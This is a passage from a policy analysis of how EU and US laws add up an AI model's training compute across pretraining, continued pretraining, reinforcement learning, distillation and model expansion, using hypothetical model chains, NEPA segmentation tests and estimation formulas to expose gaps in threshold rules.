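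If a drafter combined that definition with the invented threshold, A, B and C would be one model, and it would pass 10^26 halfway through C's reinforcement learning. It is less certain whether D would be part of that model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary, which suggests that the Commission would include a student made by the same provider. But D has its own weights, and a provider could argue that training them from scratch began a new lifecycle.

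The Commission also says that a provider should estimate its cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A company that already planned B and C when it started A would thus have to notify at the outset. If it thought of them later, it would have to notify once it knew that C would pass the threshold.

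The lifecycle does not include modifications by an unrelated company. For those, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. An outsider who made B from A would become the provider of B, since the 3 × 10^25 used is half of A's total. An outsider who made C from B would not become the provider of C, because the 2 × 10^25 used is less than a third of B's 9 × 10^25, even though C is the model that passes the threshold. The Commission decides case by case whether the modifier is an outsider, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

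A drafter who adopts lineage must also decide whether to add up the compute of a model's ancestors or of its whole family. Suppose the company also makes a second model from A, with 3.5 × 10^25 of continued pretraining aimed at a different market. The family total is then 1.25 × 10^26, but neither of the two models made from A draws on more than 9.5 × 10^25, and neither depends on the other. Only ancestors should count, unless the company later merges the two models. The drafter also needs a separate rule for how much change calls for a further review, because once C has passed the threshold, every later version of C is above it too, including one with a slightly different tone of voice.

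Lineage also becomes harder to trace when ideas carry over instead of weights or outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, then using that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count as covered, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. A record of weights and training data would not settle either question.

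Erben and colleagues write that the concept of a discrete "model" is becoming more ambiguous, and ask how to classify a model that includes components of others. They warn that each definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. They also think it is impractical to write a rule for every technique, because new techniques can appear within a year.

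### The four models under NEPA's tests

Writers on AI have borrowed mainly from NEPA's documents. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for standard disclosures about AI services, reports that the legal scholar Andrew Selbst had suggested an "algorithmic impact statement" modeled on the environmental impact statement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) draws on the history of environmental impact statements to argue for documents that change with the system. No author appears to have applied NEPA's segmentation tests to AI models, so the results below are inferences from the road and pipeline cases.

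| Test | A and B | B and C | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one automatically trigger the other? | No | No | No |
| Could the later one go ahead without the earlier? | No | No | Only with another teacher |
| Does a larger project justify both? | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Is the earlier model useful alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a sensible end point between them? | No | Arguable | Yes |
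| Does the earlier one rule out alternatives or force further spending? | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no |

The first question under NEPA is whether there is a second federal action. AI review has no direct equivalent, because no American authority issues permits for training runs. The closest question is whether the regulator has any power over the earlier run. If a foreign company outside the regulator's jurisdiction trained model A, a regulator that followed NEPA as interpreted in *Seven County* would have a weak case for including A in its review of the later model, B.

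Testing for dependence gives the clearest answer, but it groups too much work into one project. Continued pretraining of A depends on A, just as the logging in *Thomas* depended on a road to reach the timber. A hospital that fine-tunes A on its own records also depends on A, yet nobody would call the hospital's work and the original pretraining one project.

Asking whether a larger project justifies the parts would leave the hospital out, but the answer depends on what the company intended, which could differ even if the four models were identical. If the budget for A already set aside chips for B and C, A resembles the Forest Service's road. If the company sold A for a year and then acquired new data that made further training attractive, A and B look more like the two South Carolina roads in *Wilds*.

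The answer can also depend on when the question is asked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Defining the Full Scope of the Federal "Action"*, a guidance page last updated in 2016, treats actions as connected if one justifies the other or if it would be unreasonable to take one alone. It treats them as unconnected if the second comes later, may never happen and can still change. While the company is training A, B and C fit that exception well. By the time it is training C, the exception no longer applies, because A and B already exist and C makes no sense without them.

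Environmental reviewers have to consider related projects in advance, because a destroyed wetland cannot be put back. Reviewers of AI models can more often wait until a company develops model C and then count the earlier models A and B together with it, since the company can still decide not to release C. This works only while the company controls the models. If it has published A's weights, anyone can train A further, and a later review cannot undo the release.

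### Where the analogy is weak

Independent utility is the test least likely to work for a drafter. Almost any checkpoint from the later stages of pretraining would meet the low standard set in *Dole*, because the company could sell it. By that standard, A, B, C and D are four separate projects.

The reply is to apply the test to the run instead of the model it produces, and ask whether the later run would have been worth doing without the earlier one. Most of model B's value comes from the pretraining of A. If the company had spent B's 3 × 10^25 operations with no A to build on, it would have a model trained on half as much compute as A, which no company that could make A would bother to do. Reinforcement learning is even less useful alone, because a model that cannot yet attempt a task gives the training process nothing to reward. On this version of the test, neither B's run nor C's has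 independent utility. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Delaware Riverkeeper* when it gave little weight to the customers who had signed up for each stretch of pipe.

D remains a borderline case because the company could have trained a small model on ordinary text with 8 × 10^24 operations and found some buyers for it. C contributed the difference between that model and D, which an outsider would struggle to measure. The revised question also still covers the hospital, whose fine-tuning would be pointless without A. A drafter would have to add a minimum size to the question, or limit it to work by the same company and those acting for it.

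The logical termini test is harder to apply to AI development. A road can end at a city, but a developer can save a model's weights at any of thousands of training steps, and no step is a more natural place to stop than the next. FERC's lawyers made much the same argument about their pipeline endpoints and lost, but the judges in that case could point to a complete eastern leg of the pipeline, and AI development has no equivalent. The Commission's lifecycle has a definite start, but it continues for as long as the model is in use.

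The end of a project could become even less distinct if models go on learning after release, a possibility that Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Current language models mostly do not, because learning new tasks tends to erode their skill at old ones. If that changes, training and use will overlap. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that counting all the compute used to run such a model would make the threshold a poor guide to its capability. A drafter can at best choose an end point by convention, such as the release date or a fixed interval.

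Time also matters differently for AI training. A gap of several years between A and B, like the ten-year gap the judges imagined in *Delaware Riverkeeper*, would suggest that A was worth making for its own sake. It would not show whether B needed A, and B would gain as much from A's weights after five years as after five weeks. If old runs stopped counting after a cutoff, companies would have a reason to wait. Competition limits how long they would wait, since a model left for several years before its next stage of training will probably be out of date. Old weights can still become more useful if someone finds a better way to train them further, so the record of compute should stay with the weights however old they are.

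The last difficulty is that capability does not add up as land does. The total forest lost to the four pipeline projects is the sum of the separate clearings. FLOP can also be summed, but regulators care about the capability they produce. C's reinforcement learning took a third less compute than B's continued pretraining but might improve the model's programming far more. According to Erben and colleagues, total compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining used to take 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning have since weakened that link.

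Models can also become more capable after training ends. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with about four billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, once researchers gave it more computation on each problem. Adding up the compute from all of a project's training runs would not count this extra computation.

NEPA offers a partial answer because it separates two decisions that a compute threshold merges. An agency first decides which actions belong in one study, then judges how serious their combined effect is. A drafter could similarly add up the runs that belong together and then, as Heim and Koessler propose, test the models that pass the threshold. That would deal with C, but it would miss a dangerous small model whose total is below the threshold, because that model would never be tested.

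### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid drawing these lines between models by making the company the unit. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

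Such a company would have the same duties for A, B, C and D, regardless of the size of D's training run. The regulator could also look at risks that no single model presents. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Lawfare describes a similar proposal for a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with legally binding rules under a public supervisor, that would cover all frontier developers. It reports that the US executive branch is actively considering such an organization.

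Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might also spread its research spending among several legal entities so that none passes the threshold. They answer that American law already has ways to look past such divisions. Courts can hold owners liable for a sham company, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related firms, labor law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulators examine who controls whom. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

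That is persuasive for subsidiaries, but less so for two independent companies, one of which trains A and licenses it to the other for B and C. Nobody controls both, and if the division is real, the reasoning in *Hammond* would favor treating them separately. An annual spending test also has a gap that corporate law does not fill, because a company that spent $900 million in each of two years would never meet it.

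The level of spending matters more than either maneuver. At the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler used, all the compute for A, B, C and D would cost about $80 million. Even with staff and failed experiments, a company could plausibly make all four models and spend far less than $1 billion. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" for this reason, citing DeepSeek as proof that a small company can develop influential and potentially risky models. Their report appeared in June 2025, a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, and objected mainly to customary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works. Research spending is a better measure than headcount, but a high threshold would still miss a small, efficient developer.

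Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of this objection. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest firms would remain necessary but might not be adequate, and they have no very good answer for the rest. Goemans and colleagues call regulation of the developer a foundational layer that needs other measures alongside it. They doubt it can handle openly published weights or development spread across many parties, and warn that licensing could protect established firms and that internal governance could become a formality.

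Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a hybrid, in which a company comes under the rules once it has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and the rules then apply to all its activities. This handles the invented case better than either unit alone. The company's spending is irrelevant, and once it has trained C, its work on D is covered however little compute D took. California's law covers less, since a developer that has passed the threshold still owes no transparency report for a smaller model. Under the hybrid, a company could no longer escape the rules by releasing only the student, but it could still do so by keeping the count for C below 10^26. The regulator would have to add up the compute for A, B and C correctly to know that the company had passed the threshold.

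## Adding up the compute behind a model

The hypothetical model C passed 10^26 FLOP because the total included all three of its training stages. A company making such a model also uses a lot of compute to train small trial versions to choose a design, run existing models to produce training data, train helper models that score the main model's answers, and test the result. The cumulative total depends on which of these uses a rule counts, and current rules agree only on counting the training of the model itself.

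### What the laws include

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" without listing what that covers. Recital 111, a passage in the act's preamble that helps courts interpret it, includes compute used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

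Under the annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes the compute used for every update to the model's parameters and for producing synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including any the provider discards. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A provider that builds on existing weights also counts the compute used to train them.

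The Commission lets providers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that do not improve the model, such as red-teaming
- research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans"
- the training of a teacher used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- calculations that a chip repeats to save memory

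The Commission says this list may change as technology does. The broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps identify general-purpose models, providers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A provider may therefore need two totals for one model.

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as continuing after release, but a provider that kept improving a released model could argue that the words "prior to deployment" in the recital end the compute count at release. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The 2025 guidelines still appear to be current. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 text, which is probably an error.

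California and New York share a much shorter counting sentence, as CounselStack's copy of the California act and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) show. The total "shall include" the original run and later "material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The sentence does not mention synthetic data, auxiliary models, teachers or experiments. A court could read "shall include" as covering them too, but a company that left them out could fairly argue that the text did not require it to count them.

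In effect, both acts also count only the compute that the same developer used, whereas the Commission counts all the compute used to train a model, whoever used it. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and licenses it to an unrelated company, which trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, so it is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount on the model. Neither company meets that definition, so nobody would owe the duties.

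The same question could arise between two subsidiaries of one parent, because both acts pool affiliates' revenue for the $500 million test but do not expressly pool their compute. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover two companies that planned the split together. The California definitions have no equivalent.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, would keep most of this wording but refers to "substantial" modifications instead of "material" ones. Its definition of a frontier developer omits the words about what the person has used, so it might cover the second company in the example. The bill would also displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

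### Three counting rules from the Commission's experts

The study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) offers a more systematic way to decide which computation to include in the total. By default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state.

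Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as an example of an input that depends on the model's state. Choosing each move took a search of about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the moves were tailored to the program at that moment and would have been much less useful to a different one.

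The study's second rule requires two separate estimates of the total, one from the use of chips and one from the model's size and training data. The figure to compare with the threshold is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A large gap between the estimates would also be a sign to a regulator that something might be missing. The study's annex inconsistently recommends the harmonic mean instead, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. The choice rarely matters, but estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^25 have a geometric mean of 1.006 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold, and a harmonic mean of 9.6 × 10^24, which is under it.

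Under the last rule, a developer need not track small items in detail if together they make up less than 20 percent of total training compute, though the authority can still ask for any of them. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI fine-tuned using pairs of better and worse answers. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against about 4 × 10^25 for the original training. It raised an average score across several tests from 58.2 to 61.2, so leaving it out of the total seems harmless. But they concede that similar techniques can greatly improve particular capabilities with very little compute.

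The 20 percent rule is much more harmful for the invented models. C's reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^25 of its 1.1 × 10^26 total, or about 18 percent. If the company leaves it out, the total falls to 9 × 10^25 and C drops below the threshold. The hardware estimate would normally include that stage, since it covers everything the chips did, but if the other estimate omits it, the geometric mean of the two is about 9.95 × 10^25, still just under the threshold. The study's exemption covers "detailed tracking", and a drafter who borrows it should say that exempt items still go into the total as a rough figure.

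### What each exclusion lets through

Erben and colleagues would count only the final training run and ignore experiments that the developer discards. They argue that such experiments advance the field in general, much as published research does. The Commission reaches nearly the same result by excluding lessons learned by humans.

Suppose a company has 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses 2.1 × 10^25 on trial runs, which show it how to train twice as efficiently, and the other 9 × 10^24 on the final run. The final model is then about as good as one trained the old way with 1.8 × 10^25, but its official total excludes the trials and is below the EU threshold. If the trials counted, the company would need some way to divide their compute among all the models they improved, which might include five later ones. A competitor that read about the method in a paper would get the same gain without running the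 trials. Excluding them is therefore reasonable, but only tests of a model's capabilities can catch cases like this one.

Deciding what counts as discarded is harder. A branch of training that the company abandons in March may supply weights for another model in June. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the branch's compute would then count, so the company needs to keep records of it. A company may also train ten versions of a model in parallel and release the best. Erben and colleagues would appear to count only the released version. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but the Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples suggests counting all ten, since the company needed the other nine to find the best.

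The other exclusions let different things through:

| Type of compute | In the EU total for the 10^25 threshold? | In the JRC study's total? | What leaving it out permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if another model could reuse the data | A cheap final run on data that was expensive to make |
| Training a teacher or a reward model | No | Generally no | A small model that draws on a much larger one |
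| Tests and red-teaming | No | No | Little, unless the results help choose which version to release |
| Running several models together | Not mentioned | No | A group of models, each below the threshold |

The state laws mention none of these items in their sentence on counting compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their study's recommendation on synthetic data fits poorly with Recital 111. Their concerns are practical: synthetic data can be hard to distinguish from human writing, and a company that bought such data would otherwise have a smaller total than one that made its own. The guidelines partly address these concerns by exempting data that anyone can obtain.

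### Estimating from the chips

A company cannot read the total off a meter. It has to work it out, and the Commission accepts any sound method, including the two that Erben and colleagues describe. The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N × H × L × U

Here N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, L is the training time in seconds, and U is the utilization, the share of peak speed achieved in training. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. It runs them for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million × 0.4, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of chips changes partway through, the company calculates each period separately and adds the results.

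Utilization is the hardest input to estimate. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could therefore estimate this run's total at anywhere from about 1.0 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The peak speed also depends on the number format. The same chip typically does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so using the wrong rating can double or halve the estimate.

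The method's strength is that it works without knowing how the company trained the model, because searches, generated attempts and repeated calculations all show up as chip time. For the same reason, it cannot separate work that a rule counts from work it excludes if both ran on the same chips. It also misses computing on machines the company does not control, such as those running a rival's model that the company queries over the internet.

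### Estimating from the model

The other method starts from the model and its data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For ordinary training,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is now the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust the weights and costs about twice as much. Two plus four is six.

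Training a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If this is the same model as in the hardware example, the geometric mean of the two estimates is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 10^12 parameters in total and used a fifth of them for each token, using the total in the formula would give 9 × 10^25, five times the correct figure. The Commission offers the version with total parameters only for some dense models, in which every parameter is active.

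The shortcut works well for plain pretraining. Erben and colleagues checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

The standard formula works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes roughly one forward pass, or two operations per active parameter. If the model writes ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, the writing takes 20 operations for every 6 used in training. A company that applied the formula only to the tokens it trained on would report less than a quarter of the compute for that stage. The Commission's general rule seems to include all of that compute.

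New number formats could also weaken the formula. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with very simple operations. Using published energy figures, Erben and colleagues calculate that the formula's factor of 6 could shrink to about 0.16, which would make the reported total almost 40 times smaller. They recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so it is unclear how it would treat a design that relied mostly on integers. That question does not arise under the American state laws.

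Both formulas also work with planned figures. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins that it will pass a threshold, although stages it adds later can still push the total over.

### How large the error is

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates for models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some differed by much more. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each.

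The true total may still differ from the estimates by more than 18 percent, because both estimates can be wrong in the same direction, for example if a company forgets the same training stage in each. The 23 estimates also come from developers who chose to disclose their methods, and developers trying to stay under a threshold might behave differently.

The error makes little difference to the worked example, because the model would still be above 10^25 even if 1.9 × 10^25 were 1.4 times too high. It matters much more for a model with estimates of 9.3 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, which are also 1.4 times apart but fall on either side of the threshold. Their geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, so under the study's rule the model is over the threshold.

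The answer is less certain under the Commission's guidelines, which let a provider choose its own method as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. A provider could use the lower figure in good faith and decide that it need not notify. Any model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. Providers have had more reason to care about this since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

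Erben and colleagues regard errors of this size as tolerable because compute thresholds are spaced by factors of ten. They are right if a rule is meant to find the largest models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a 30 percent error amounts to about two months of growth.

The 20 percent exemption was chosen to match the measurement error, but the two can compound. If a model's true total is 1.45 × 10^25, the reported total drops to 1.16 × 10^25 when the developer leaves out a fifth, and to about 9.8 × 10^24 if the estimate is also 1.18 times too low. A company dividing its work to avoid review will choose a total close to the threshold, where errors of this size decide whether the rule applies.

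## Continued pretraining and chains of runs below the threshold

A developer can put more than 10^26 operations into a model without starting a run of that size. The invented company did this when it made A, B and C with 6 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations, a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Drafters and researchers have proposed several rules for such chains, which differ mainly in what they compare each new run with.

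### How a second run builds on the first

To resume training, a developer loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, usually stored with the training program's record of its recent adjustments. If the data and settings stay the same, the pause makes almost no difference. Someone who has only the weights can also continue training on different data, so one company can further train a model that another has published or licensed.

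A scaling law gives a rough estimate of the second run's benefit. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use one in which the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15. By that law, a new model trained with only B's 3 × 10^25 operations would have a loss about 11 percent higher than A's. Using the same operations to continue training A would bring A's loss about 6 percent below its original value. The second figure assumes that two runs in sequence work as well as one run of their combined size, which is a fair approximation if the model is large enough to use the extra training.

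The gains also carry over into reinforcement learning. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, made its Composer 2 model by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, on mostly code and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a smaller experiment. The company continued the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model with a small, a medium and a large amount of compute, then gave each version the same kind of short fine-tuning and an identical reinforcement learning run. Versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. The experiment is weak evidence for other kinds of training, because it covered only three versions of one small model, which Cursor tested itself and only on code, but the result is what the scaling law would suggest.

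Chains have a limit because the developer fixes the model's size before the first run. Developers commonly increase the data in proportion to the number of parameters, so the ideal size grows with the square root of the compute. A model sized for 6 × 10^25 operations would be about a quarter smaller than ideal at 1.1 × 10^26, which is tolerable, but less than a third of the ideal size after a tenfold increase in compute. A company that plans the whole chain in advance can start with a larger model. Otherwise it will eventually want to start again. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

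### Adding parameters to a trained model

Model expansion gets around the size limit. The developer copies the weights of a trained model into part of a larger one, fills in the remaining parameters, and trains the result. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch.

Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute, depending on the technique. The 76 percent comes from an image model, and their results for language models range from about 22 to 60 percent. The language models they name, such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium, have at most a few hundred million parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings. The results show that expansion can save compute,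 but they are weak evidence of how much a developer would save near 10^26.

If the company expands A and trains the larger model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the two runs together pass 10^26. A rule that adds their operations, as the European Commission's rule on existing weights does, covers the case.

The compute saved by expansion is harder to deal with. Suppose a model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, expanding a small model halved the compute, and training that small model took only about 1 percent of the total. At that rate, the company would need roughly 7.6 × 10^25 operations, including the small model, and would stay below the threshold even with every run counted.

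Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest saving. That would cover the example, but also some developers who had saved almost no compute. Cursor added layers to Kimi K2.5 that predict several tokens ahead, so that it could serve the model faster. A loosely worded rule would treat those layers as expansion and cut the threshold by half or more. Developers also save compute with better data and architectures, so it is hard to see why expansion alone should lower the threshold.

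A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 took a broader approach. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included the expanded model, whatever technique reduced its training compute, but it would also have required developers to predict benchmark results before they had a model to test. The final bill used a fixed threshold.

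### A plain running total

The simplest rule for chains is to add all the compute in a model's history and apply the threshold to the sum. When a developer combines several earlier models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of them. A, B and C each have at most one parent, so this difference does not affect their totals.

Pistillo and Villalobos object that such a total would include every minor adjustment. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. When they wrote, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They thought regulators could not practically track so many.

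This objection is weaker than it looks when the threshold is 10^26 operations. Meta used about 4 × 10^25 to train Llama 3.1 405B, so someone who adds 1 percent is still far below the threshold and can tell without an exact record. The difficulty arises with models trained just below the threshold. If a company publishes a model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 operations, a hospital that adds 1 percent by fine-tuning it on medical records ends up above 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B already exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, so every modified copy does too, however little training the new owner adds.

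A plain total therefore suits a single developer, who has the records and chooses the size of each run. Applying it to outsiders requires some minimum, which the percentage rules provide.

### The 15 percent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", and reasoned that only such retraining gives a model new general capabilities. They treated the smallest improvement that a test can reliably detect as the sign of a new capability.

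The derivation uses data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper on scaling laws, where the loss varied by about 1 percent by chance. To be about 95 percent certain that an improvement is real, they want the loss to fall by 2 percent. With the exponent of 0.15, the necessary increase in compute x satisfies

(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98

which gives x = 0.144, or 14.4 percent. They round this up to 15 percent to avoid false positives.

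The calculation is sound, but its result depends on how small a change in loss researchers can detect, not on how much the change matters. If they could reliably detect a 1 percent fall in loss, the same formula would put the limit at about 7 percent. The scaling law also describes general pretraining, while companies usually fine-tune on narrow data, and reinforcement learning does not aim to reduce this kind of loss. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute. The figure makes more sense as an administrative limit, because they estimate that 15 percent of a 10^26 run would cost more than $15 million, so a hospital or university group would rarely reach it.

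One of their examples is confusing. They write that the rule would bring models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold, but as worded it would not, because such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 to reach 10^26. Since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15 percent of 10^26, they may have meant using that many operations to fine-tune a model already at the threshold.

The words "in the aggregate" matter more than the percentage. Suppose a company starts with A and makes four additions, each just under 15 percent of the total so far:

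| Addition | Compute added | New total | Share of the model it started from | All additions as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^25 | Just under 15% | Just under 15% |
| 2 | 1.04 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 | Just under 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.19 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | Just under 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 1.37 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Just under 15% | 75% |

A rule that tested each addition separately would count none of them, and the official total would remain 6 × 10^25. A rule that compared their sum with A would start counting them at the second addition, and the fourth would take the total past 10^26.

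The company could still dispute what "the AI model" refers to. After each step, it could release the result under a new name, count all training so far as that model's original training, and start a new 15 percent allowance. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this in another passage, where they refer to the "original training compute". A drafter could define the original as the first model in the chain. Comparing the sum of all additions, including those from earlier steps, with the current total would also work. The limit would then be about 17.6 percent of the first model's training compute, because the current total includes the additions.

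Aggregation also limits how much uncounted training the exemption allows. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations could gain another 15 percent uncounted and reach about 1.15 × 10^26. That 15 percent is smaller than the 30 percent error that the Commission allows in estimates. If each addition is assessed separately, the total has no upper limit. Seventeen additions of 15 percent each would take a model from 10^25 to 10^26, though its fixed size would by then make further training inefficient.

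Pistillo and Villalobos addressed their proposal to the Commerce Department under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and no American authority adopted it. It could still influence how people read the state laws. California and New York count "material modifications" to an earlier model, but the sentence that includes them gives no percentage. A company might use the 15 percent figure to argue that a small addition is not material. If a court accepted that argument for each addition separately, the four-step chain would stay below the threshold.

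### The Commission's one-third test

The Commission uses the running total for a single provider, so all the company's runs in the last two examples would count. Its one-third test applies only to outsiders, whom the guidelines call downstream modifiers. A modifier who uses more than a third of the original model's training compute takes on a provider's duties, though for an ordinary general-purpose model those duties cover only the modification, such as its new training data.

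The Commission chose a relative figure because processing a fixed amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. It expected that adding a third of the original training compute would change the model significantly. Unlike Pistillo and Villalobos, it gave no calculation to support its figure.

An outsider modifying a model often won't know how much compute the original took. If the outsider cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Suppose a company adds 4 × 10^24 to a systemic-risk model that took 5 × 10^25. If it knows the original figure, it is not a provider, because it has added only 8 percent. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, it is a provider, because its addition exceeds the default. The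 stricter default gives modifiers a reason to ask for the original figure.

The test has no similar protection against a series of modifiers. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold. A second company adds 30 percent, bringing the total to 7.8 × 10^24, and a third adds 30 percent to that. The total is now 1.014 × 10^25, which is 1.69 times the original compute and over the threshold. Neither modifier added as much as a third of the compute used to train the model it received, so possibly nobody would have to notify the Commission.

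The guidelines' section on downstream modifiers has no rule for adding up successive modifications. It refers to "the modification", in the singular, and to the "original model", without specifying which model is the original after several modifications. If it is the first model in the chain, the last company added compute equal to 39 percent of that model's training compute and becomes the provider. It would then have to include the compute used to produce the weights it started from, which would take its total over 10^25.

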